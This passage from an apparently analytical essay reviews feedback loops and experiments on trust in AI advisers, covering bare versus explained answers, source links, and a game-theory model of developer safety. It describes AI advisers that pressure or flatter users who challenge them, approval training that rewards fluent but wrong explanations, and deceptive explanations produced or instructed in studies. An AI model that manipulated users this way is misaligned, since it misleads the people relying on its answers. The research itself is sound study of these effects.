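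Some data support the model, which accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in an experiment where 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant with occasional faults. But every trial began under automatic control, so the operators always saw the automation operate. The fit is therefore weak evidence about people who have stopped looking. The slower return to invisible automation comes only from simulation.

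The drift back to first impressions can also end distrust, which is permanent in the restaurant example only because the visitor's estimate doesn't drift. Gao and Lee found that a *b*₀ of about 50 fitted slightly better than much smaller or larger values. If the visitor's estimate drifted back towards 0.7 at that rate, it would pass 0.6 after 37 evenings and she would try the AI again.

### A rising norm

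When users distrust unexplained answers, advisers have a reason to explain more. Once most answers come with explanations, the few that don't stand out, and users may become more suspicious of them than before. Advisers then have even more reason to explain.

The growth in suspicion is the step that can fail. In the previous section's Bayesian example, a bare answer lowered the user's belief that her adviser was reliable from 0.8 to 0.44. If reliable advisers explained 99% of their answers instead of 90%, and unreliable ones still explained 50%, a bare answer would lower it to 0.07. But if unreliable advisers explained 95%, a bare answer would again lower it to 0.44, because unreliable advisers would still be five times as likely as reliable ones to give a bare answer. So the loop works only if good advisers take up explaining faster than bad ones, which is doubtful for chatbots.

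This loop would not lower a rational user's overall trust either. Each bare answer would reduce her trust more, but there would be fewer of them, so her belief averaged over bare and explained answers would still be 0.8. The loop would hurt honest advisers who have a good answer but can't explain it, such as the mechanic who doesn't like the sound of a car. Real users might generalise from the rare bare answer more than Bayes' rule allows, and then average trust could fall too.

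Experimenters could test the loop by getting some people used to explained answers and others used to unexplained ones, then giving everyone the same unexplained answer. If the people used to explanations trusted it no less than the others did, nothing would drive the loop.

### Persuasion under challenge

A user who questions an AI's answer may get more pressure to accept it instead of better reasons. The AI might repeat itself more confidently, flatter her, or bury her objection under a long list of considerations. If she later realises what happened, she has grounds to distrust the AI's motives as well as its answer. She then challenges it more readily next time and meets more pressure. In a field study, consultants met more persuasion when they challenged an AI, which gives some support to the first half of this loop.

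The second half of the loop requires users to notice the pressure. Unnoticed pressure restores trust, at least for a while. Suppose that it raises trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale and that noticed pressure lowers trust by 40. Pressing harder then lowers average trust only if users notice more than one time in five. Below that rate, the adviser gains trust by pressing, whether or not its answers are good. Rising trust can therefore be a worse sign than falling trust, because it may mean that users are missing the pressure. A questionnaire wouldn't show whether trust rose for that reason.

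The loop would fail if AI advisers responded to challenges mostly by giving sounder reasons or conceding the point. It would also fail if people who learned that an AI had pressured them kept trusting it as much as before, perhaps because they blamed the company or already expected a machine to behave that way.

An adviser that agrees with the user too readily could create the same kind of feedback loop, once she notices that it abandons correct answers even when her objections are silly.

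### Training on approval

Distrust can also change how an adviser answers through its developers. Users, or people whom developers pay to compare answers, give unexplained answers low ratings. Developers train the next version to produce answers that earn high ratings, so it explains more. If raters can't tell sound reasons from fluent ones, the new version will explain its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Users who act on well-explained wrong answers then learn that explanations prove little, and they may ask for longer ones or stop believing the adviser.

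Suppose raters give an answer one point for being right and two points for including an explanation. A wrong answer with an explanation then scores higher than a right answer without one. Training on these ratings still favours being right, because a right answer with an explanation scores highest. But adding an explanation is easier than getting a hard question right, so training would probably produce more explanations before it improved accuracy on hard questions.

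This loop is slower than the others because nothing changes until a new version comes out. The person who marks down an unexplained answer may not be the one whom a fluent mistake later misleads, so a study that follows individual users could miss the loop.

The loop depends on what raters reward. If they check the explanations, or if developers mark answers against known facts, the same training should make explanations more accurate and trust in them better founded. Evidence would refute the loop if it showed that successive versions of a model explained wrong answers no more often or convincingly than earlier ones, or that users kept trusting explained answers after these had misled them. Measurements of trained models bear on the first possibility, but testing the second requires following users for a long time.

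### How strong a loop is

A loop that lowers trust a little further after each fall need not destroy it. Suppose that each unit of lost trust comes back round the loop as a further loss of *g* units. The first unit leads to a loss of *g*, which leads to a loss of *g*², and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

The loop doubles the original loss if *g* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and trust falls until it reaches some limit, such as the point at which the user stops using the AI.

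A damping loop has a negative *g*. If each unit of lost trust leads the adviser to win back half a unit, *g* is −0.5 and an initial loss of one unit shrinks to a lasting loss of two-thirds of a unit. When several loops act at the same speed, their strengths add up. A reinforcing loop of 0.5 and a damping loop of −0.3 would give a *g* of 0.2, and the same initial loss would grow to 1.25 units.

In principle, one could measure *g* by lowering some users' trust by a known amount, for instance with a single planted error. One would then follow them and a control group over many exchanges. If the gap in trust between the groups started at 10 points and settled at 15, *g* would be a third. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI adviser.

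A single value of *g* can be misleading, though, because the visitor's *g* is small above the threshold and jumps when she falls below it. She recovers from a bad meal if she has just had several good ones, but the same meal drives her away if it comes on the first evening. Averages over many users could hide this, because an average fall of 5 points might mean that everyone became slightly warier or that one user in ten left for good.

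### Damping loops

In the simplest damping loop, a user's doubt leads her to ask why, and the adviser gives reasons she can check. If the answer was right, checking them removes her doubt. If it was wrong, her trust rightly falls further.

If a user doubts an answer, she can look it up without the adviser's help. Distrust can therefore lead users to check answers more closely, or to ignore them and lose the chance to learn from them. Denrell's theorems cover both cases. If learners take more samples after a bad start than after a good one, the bias reverses, and on average they overrate the option. Swapping the numbers in his example, so that the learner tries ten more times after a negative start and once more after a positive one, gives an expected error of +0.141. The effect of distrust in AI advisers therefore depends on what users do when they become suspicious, and that probably depends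 on how much trouble it is to check.

An adviser may also protect its credibility by sometimes declining to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), some participants used an AI that sometimes abstained from giving advice, while a control group always received it. The results were clearest for experts whose first answer to a question was wrong. In the control group, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the session. Among those who had seen the AI abstain, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%, ending 25.8 percentage points above the control group. Abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance.

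One possible reason is that admitting ignorance makes an adviser's other answers more believable. But the subgroup is small (the analysis had an N of 182), and among other users abstention lowered acceptance. Users' distrust also didn't cause the abstentions, so the experiment supports one link of a damping loop but doesn't show whether real advisers would respond to distrust by abstaining.

### "Trust or Check?"

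Whether people trust, check or leave also affects which systems developers benefit from building. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this in *Trust or Check?* using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. They define trust as checking less often, which is a behaviour, whereas questionnaires measure trust as an attitude.

The game has two populations, developers and users. Developers make either safe AI, at an extra cost *c*, or unsafe AI, for which they incur a penalty *v* when someone adopts it. Users have five strategies. They can always adopt the AI without checking it, or never adopt it. They can also play tit for tat, which means adopting at first, checking every round, and stopping when the AI proves unsafe. The other two strategies are variants of tit for tat. In one, users check only occasionally after several safe rounds. In the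 other, they give up on the AI after several unsafe rounds and check only occasionally whether things have improved.

A user gains *b*ᵤ from safe AI and *μb*ᵤ from unsafe AI, where a negative *μ* means that unsafe AI harms her. Each check costs her *ε*. A developer gains *b*꜀ whenever someone adopts its AI. In their simulations Bashir and colleagues mostly set both benefits to 4, *c* to 0.5, *μ* to −0.2 and the number of rounds to ten, with thresholds of three rounds and a 25% chance of checking thereafter. With a penalty of 0.1 and a checking cost of 0.5, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

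| User's strategy | User, if AI is safe | User, if unsafe | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Relax after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Give up after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

A developer that cuts corners earns 3.90 if its users never check, compared with 3.50 for building safe AI. If its users do check, it loses them after one round and averages 0.39. If everyone adopts the AI at least once, cutting corners earns more only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a fairly small share of checkers is enough to deter developers from doing it.

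The share *x*ᵢ of users who follow strategy *i* grows when its payoff *f*ᵢ beats the average payoff *f̄* among users, and the share *α* of safe developers grows when safety pays:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

d*α*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *α*)(*f*(safe) − *f*(unsafe))

Writing *x* for the share of users who always adopt, *y* for the share who never do, and *r* for the number of rounds, the advantage of making safe AI is

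*f*(safe) − *f*(unsafe) = *b*꜀(1 − *y*) − *c* − (*b*꜀ − *v*)[*x* + (1 − *x* − *y*)/*r*]

When nobody adopts AI, *y* is 1 and this comes to −*c*. A safe developer then pays for safety and gets nothing back, so developers stop investing in it, and users are right to stay away. Distrust and bad products then reinforce each other. With the numbers above, and with all the remaining users checking, this loop starts once about 86% of users have left.

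Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable in the long run:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and AI is unsafe | Unsafe AI harms users (*μ* < 0) |
| Everyone adopts, and AI is unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits users (*μ* > 0), and the penalty is below the cost of safety (*v* < *c*) |
| Everyone adopts, and AI is safe | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety (*v* > *c*) |

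If unsafe AI harms users and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and which one the market reaches depends on its history. If users have already left, a heavier penalty can't bring them back, because in this model developers pay it only when someone adopts their product.

None of the three outcomes has every user checking. Once all developers are safe, users who skip checking do better because they save *ε*. This can produce cycles when the penalty is low, as in the simulations with a penalty of 0.1. Developers stayed safe when *ε* was small. When *ε* was 0.5, users checked less, developers became unsafe, and users then checked more until developers became safe again. When *ε* was 1, the cycle ended, leaving unsafe AI that nobody used.

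Safe development survived higher checking costs when simulated users learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. It survived at a cost of 1 and collapsed only at 2. When users tried a strategy at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still making safe AI at a cost of 2. As in the restaurant example, it helps if some people occasionally try what they would normally avoid.

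The results are all theoretical. The model assumes that all users can check equally well and that every check reveals the truth, and it represents regulators only by the penalty. It doesn't include explanations or persuasion, but they could be added. Reasons that a user can verify would lower *ε*, which favours safe developers. If the reasons merely reassured her, she would go from checking to always adopting, and unsafe developers earn their 3.90 against users who always adopt.

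## Experiments comparing unexplained and explained answers

Experimenters can test whether missing reasons reduce trust, the cycle's second link, by showing people the same AI answers with and without explanations. If some of the answers are wrong, experimenters can also test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them agree more.

In 1978 Langer, Blank and Chanowitz reported that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty or "placebic" one, such as wanting to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Kim and colleagues cite later studies in which flawed or meaningless explanations raised people's trust and reliance. They also cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, one of several experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong.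 Most of this earlier AI research used specialised programs that sort cases into categories, not chatbots.

### How people respond to bare answers

Kim and colleagues ran their main experiment online in August 2024 with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the 50 people in a pilot group had answered it correctly. Each came with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI system presented as a prototype. Kim and colleagues had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on LLMs, so that they could control what participants saw.

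Theta gave four kinds of answer: bare, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, and with both. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer of each kind and never learned which were right. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The right bare answer was a single sentence stating that it doesn't. The explained version added that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million.

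Participants gave the same answer as Theta this often:

| | Bare | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong unexplained answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible.

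An explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by nearly 5 when it was wrong, but participants still accepted almost three-quarters of the unexplained answers. At the end, 28 of the 308 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One complained that without an explanation the answer was "too hard to trust".

Explanations affected what people thought of an answer much more than whether they accepted it. Participants rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7, and right answers averaged 2.58 when bare and 5.52 with an explanation. After a right bare answer, 71.4% wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% after an explained one. This supports the beginning of the cycle's third link, in which users challenge bare answers, though participants may just have been curious. Theta never replied, so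 the experiment can't show what would have happened after a challenge.

Every participant saw both explained and unexplained answers, so the unexplained ones may have looked worse by comparison. The same comparison would drive the feedback loop in which people grow more suspicious of unexplained answers as explanations become normal. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, avoided this comparison by showing explained and unexplained answers to separate groups.

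Their 589 participants, also American and online, rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. For 289 people the verdict was only "This is true" or "This is false". The other 300 also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early LLM. About half the verdicts were wrong, and Danry and colleagues call these deceptive. They produced the explanations by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because..." for each headline, regardless of the facts, and then selected the most relevant results. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named a city where it would stop.

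Adding up the coefficients of their regression gives these average final ratings:

| Headline | Verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | "False" | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" | 2.39 | 2.64 |

People believed the bare verdicts to a considerable extent. A wrong verdict instead of a right one, with no reasons, lowered the rating of a true headline by 1.01 points and raised that of a false one by 0.71. With explanations, the differences were 1.41 and 1.03. So the bare verdict had about 70% of the influence of the explained one, even among people who had no explained verdicts to compare it with. (Danry and colleagues give larger figures for true headlines, a fall of 1.72 and a further fall of 0.72. But those are interaction terms, which describe how the effect on true headlines differs from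 the effect on false ones, and they overstate the effects when read alone.)

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, a preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), describes the second half of the same experiment, in which 610 other people judged trivia instead of headlines. Verdicts without explanations had a larger effect than they did with headlines, shifting ratings by 1.38 points for true statements and 1.19 for false ones, and explanations didn't add significantly to the effect of a wrong verdict. This is roughly what the theories of advice predict, since few people hold firm opinions about trivia or lose much by believing a false statement.

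An error in the preprint gives some reason to doubt the trivia results, though. Its example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment also contained this error, participants who accepted the "deceptive" explanation were correct.

### Better decisions or more agreement

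In the experiment on headlines, explanations of correct verdicts moved people's ratings closer to the truth by 0.15 points for true headlines and 0.07 points for false ones. Explanations of wrong verdicts moved ratings 0.25 points further from the truth for both kinds of headline. About half the verdicts were wrong, so explanations made ratings less accurate overall.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones, is based on a different comparison. Ratings of headlines moved by 0.39 points on average after an honest explained verdict and by 0.68 after a deceptive one. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may persuade by being more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, so honest verdicts mostly matched them and left little room for change. The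 researchers also did not preregister this comparison, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison with bare verdicts.

Half-wrong advisers are useful to experimenters, who need plenty of errors to study, but people rarely keep using one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a better one. They showed 623 laypeople 12 photographs of skin and asked whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Participants judged every photograph once with an AI's help and once without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation:

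- a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

The fourth group's help was nearly a bare answer, though the confidence level gave people a little to go on. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI:

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
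|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with larger gains when the AI was right and larger losses when it was wrong, and written explanations had the largest of both. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, but written explanations did significantly more harm than a bare prediction when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the same pattern from the study, with a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

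Three dermatologists had scored each explanation for correctness and for how much it would help with a diagnosis, but participants weren't responding to the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped laypeople more than heat maps or similar photographs did, and this advantage was more noticeable when the explanations had low scores. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

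Even so, the written explanations had the best overall result, because these laypeople were not relying on the AI enough. They averaged 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it, but would have scored 83.3% by copying its answer on every image. Almost anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, as the confident paragraph did for the imaginary user in the first section.

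Whether an explanation improves decisions on average therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that adding an explanation makes people's answers better by *G* when the AI is right and worse by *L* when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the explanation helps on average when

*a* × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *L*, which means *a* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The three experiments give quite different thresholds:

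| Experiment | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 29% |
| Xu and colleagues, moles, written explanations | 4.8 points | 6.5 points | 58% |
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | 0.11 on the 5-point scale | 0.25 on the 5-point scale | 69% |

If explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers equally, the threshold would be 50%. A lower threshold suggests that explanations helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a higher one suggests that explanations persuaded people more when the AI was wrong. By this test, there is only weak evidence of better judgement, and only on the factual questions. Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases in agreement. People also agreed with 78% of the wrong answers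 that came without explanations, so explanations had less room to raise that figure.

An AI that is right 90% of the time is above all three thresholds. Its users would probably make better decisions with explanations than without, but they would be no better at noticing its mistakes and might well be worse. The calculation assumes that people would treat such an AI as they treated the less accurate ones in the experiments. It also counts every mistake equally, even though a layperson who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may die of it, whereas the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment. Xu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from judgements of harmless moles.

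Kim and colleagues cite a small fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 participants in each condition, in which explanations from an LLM also increased people's reliance on it, including when it was wrong.

### Users who know the subject

An explanation should be more useful to people who can judge it. In the second part of their study, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to type in the three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and using it raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

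Bare predictions helped the physicians most, with a gain of 25.8 points, and written explanations helped least, with 17.7. Zewe reports that physicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The confidence interval runs from written explanations being 20.7 points worse than bare predictions to 4.4 points better. The result makes it unlikely that written explanations helped much more than bare predictions, and it gives no sign that bare answers deterred the physicians.

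When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, whatever kind of help they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, which is plausible, but the task alone could have produced this result. If physicians got only about one diagnosis in nine right on their own, they had few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. Laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

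To allow for the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than the physicians were "deferential". This is better evidence that expertise matters, but it depends on the definition of "deferential", which Xu and colleagues apply to anyone who got images right only when the AI did. A physician who ignored the AI but made her own mistakes on the images it got wrong would count as deferential too. The definition works better for laypeople choosing between two answers, but the AI was wrong on only two images, so some of them must have met the definition by bad luck.

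Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge how accurate they were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. This matters because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among laypeople, written explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

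Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in which an LLM could explain a radiology diagnosis, and found that step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' diagnoses. Physicians who saw this reasoning did 7.2% better than those who saw a diagnosis without explanation (P = 0.040), and 9.7% better than those who saw a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that might account for the findings. The differential diagnosis therefore seems to have been no better than no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and may notice something she had missed. However, the physicians worked from written-up cases, without the pressures of a clinic.

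Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew about the topic of each headline. Those who said they knew more were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. However, people answered this question after rating the headline, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

Real expertise may also protect less against deferring to the AI when the AI answers first. In half of Xu and colleagues' groups, people saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this order, the largest increase for any kind of help. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is mixed, because final accuracy was about the same in either order for both physicians and laypeople.

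### Distrust of bare answers or a preference for explained ones

Comparing bare answers with explained ones can't show by itself whether missing explanations cause distrust. Suppose people follow 60% of an AI's bare answers and 75% of the same answers with explanations. Two different effects could produce these figures. People may have been ready to follow 75% of the answers from any respectable AI until the missing reasons made them less willing. In that case, an AI that gives bare answers loses trust, which could start the cycle. Equally, people may have been ready to follow 60%, and the explanations raised that to 75%, in which case an AI that gives bare answers merely fails to gain trust.

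Researchers need a third measurement, as a baseline, to tell these apart. The right baseline depends on what people are thought to distrust. If it is the answer itself, the natural baseline is what they would have thought without seeing it. Someone who gives the answer no credence will stay at that baseline, and someone who takes it as a sign that the opposite is true will move away from the answer.

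By this standard, people gave bare answers a good deal of credence in all three experiments. In Kim and colleagues' pilot, which used no AI, fewer than half of the participants answered each question correctly. When Theta gave a bare answer that was right, 67.2% of participants answered correctly. If the pilot group was typical, at least 17 in every 100 participants were right because they accepted Theta's answer. In the other two experiments, people made judgements both with and without the AI. Bare verdicts on headlines and bare predictions about moles both moved people towards the AI's answer, including when it was wrong.

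A stricter baseline is how much trust the answers deserved. Theta and the headline AI were right about half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. Ideal users who knew this would have ignored them, so people relied too much on their unexplained answers. The mole AI was right more often than the people it was helping, but they relied on it too little. Participants in the first two experiments couldn't have known how accurate the AI was, because nobody told them whether its answers were right, so they were probably going by their opinion of AI in general.

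The cycle also requires unexplained answers to lower people's opinion of the AI from what it was before the AI had answered anything. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an explained AI significantly more than a conventional one, which fits the physicians' wish for explanations in the MYCIN survey. But the study compares two kinds of AI with each other, so it doesn't show whether the conventional one lowered dermatologists' trust or just didn't raise it.

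The other experiments came close to measuring this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure participants' general opinion of Theta. Danry and colleagues asked everyone six questions about the AI's ability, benevolence and integrity, but they used the scores to predict who would believe its verdicts. Participants who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts given without explanations, and explanations did not strengthen that tendency. Since separate groups saw the unexplained and explained verdicts, comparing their average scores would show whether trust differed between the groups, but not which group's trust had changed.

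An experiment could settle the matter with four groups who all start with the same description of an AI:

| What the group sees before rating the AI | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | What people expect of the AI |
| Several bare answers | Whether bare answers lower trust |
| The same answers with explanations | Whether explanations raise it |
| The same bare answers, with a notice that the AI cannot explain | Whether people mind a missing explanation or a withheld one |

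If the second group trusted the AI less than the first did, bare answers would have caused distrust. If those two groups trusted it equally and only the third trusted it more, people would simply prefer explanations. The fourth group would test the economists' theory of disclosure, which predicts less suspicion of an adviser who has nothing to disclose. People would have to find the answers hard to judge. Otherwise, the quality of the answers would affect trust more than how the AI presented them.

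### Checkable explanations

If people can't tell good explanations from bad ones, the obvious remedy is to give them explanations they can check. An explanation is checkable if a user can compare part of it with a source, a calculation or her own knowledge more easily than she could answer the question herself. If these explanations work, users should agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

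In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources to bare answers raised agreement with the AI system, Theta, by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered agreement by 10 points when Theta was wrong. Explanations without sources raised agreement in both cases. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its sources contradicted its answer.

The benefit is smaller than it could have been because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Overall, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The sources may not account for the whole difference, since people who opened them may have been more careful in other ways. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a source still ended up with Theta's wrong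 answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

People checked more when someone was watching. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people thinking aloud while using ChatGPT on similar questions, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each following square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the error after looking at the sources. Questioning ChatGPT seems to have achieved little. When participants went through their questions again with follow-up prompts, some of which challenged its answer, they submitted the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that asking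 "why?" will usually expose an error.

A paragraph of explanation also seems to weaken the effect of sources. When Theta was wrong, people agreed with 68.2% of the answers that had only sources and 76.9% of those that had an explanation as well. They may have been less inclined to open the sources once they had read a satisfying paragraph, though that difference was small and could be chance. Whether to leave out the paragraph again depends on how often the AI is right. The first column of figures below gives participants' actual accuracy. The second estimates it for an AI that is right 80% of the time, on the assumption that people would respond as they did to Theta:

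| Theta's answer | Theta right 50% of the time | Theta right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Showing sources alone works best if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding the explanation works better, because it leads people to accept more right answers they would have rejected than wrong answers they would have caught.

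Readers can spot some faulty explanations without an outside source, because the explanations contradict themselves. One of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that work out at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when a wrong answer had a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

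Danry and colleagues found a similar effect for logical validity. They judged whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. For false headlines, deceptive explanations that failed this test were 0.35 points less convincing on the five-point scale. That is about as much as deceptive explanations had added to the effect of a wrong verdict. They suggest teaching people to spot bad arguments, which might help, but a careful liar can argue validly from false premises.

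An explanation can pass the user's check even when the answer is wrong, which is a more awkward problem for the remedy. In one case from Xu and colleagues, the AI called a harmless but abnormal mole a melanoma and explained that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A layperson could confirm this from the photograph, but to judge whether it supported the diagnosis, she would also need to know that abnormal moles can be lopsided without being cancerous. Xu and colleagues report that the written explanations in their study rarely described features that weren't there, but often relied on ambiguous ones.

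The similar photographs in that experiment had the same weakness, because the system chose photographs with the same diagnosis as its own prediction. When it wrongly predicted melanoma, people compared the mole with melanomas and saw a resemblance. Their accuracy fell by 17.0 points, more than with a bare prediction but less than with a written explanation. Such photographs seem checkable, and Xu and colleagues recommend them for laypeople because they encourage comparison. Including photographs of harmless moles alongside the melanomas would have made a fairer test, because the user could then see which group the mole resembled more.

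A check is useful only if wrong answers fail it more often than right ones. Sources met this condition in the experiment with Theta because they came from outside the AI and were mostly accurate. But sources don't always meet it. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that popular LLM search engines often make statements that their sources don't support, and that ChatGPT has invented sources. Some of their participants wrote that the mere presence of links made Theta more credible. Links may be another placebic reason for people who never open them.

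Designers can also try to get people to check an AI's answers themselves. Danry and colleagues describe experiments in which restricting access to an AI's recommendations made people think harder about its explanations and rely on it less when it was wrong. In their own earlier experiment, an AI that framed its explanations as questions helped people notice flawed arguments better than one that simply explained, even though the explaining AI was always right. But people found the restricted systems more demanding and might not choose to use them, so a developer who trains a model on users' approval would have little reason to build in such restrictions.

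## Experiments on repeated advice: how trust is lost, and whether it returns

Nobody told the people who judged Theta's answers, or an AI's verdicts on headlines, whether the AI had been right. Regular users sometimes find out, and someone who has caught a chatbot in two mistakes this week may take its next answer less seriously. The cycle requires doubt to carry over like this from one exchange to the next.

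### Track records with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which an adviser built up a good or bad record over four questions and then tried to change people's minds about a fifth.

Participants began by answering 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. In one question, a person floating in a canoe in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down, because a rock in the canoe displaces its own weight of water, while a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students got this right.

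Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's model GPT-4.5. For each question, Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and that it could lie. They chose the first four questions from those the participant had answered most confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer on all four, a mixed adviser on two, and an unhelpful adviser on none. Every adviser agreed with the participant on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not judge how helpful an adviser was from how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

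In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 other students did not. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it for half of them. They switched this often:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
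| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Some students would have switched anyway, because they had been close to guessing. Jones and colleagues assume that a person whose confidence in her first answer is *c* would switch by chance with probability

(1 − *c*) / 2

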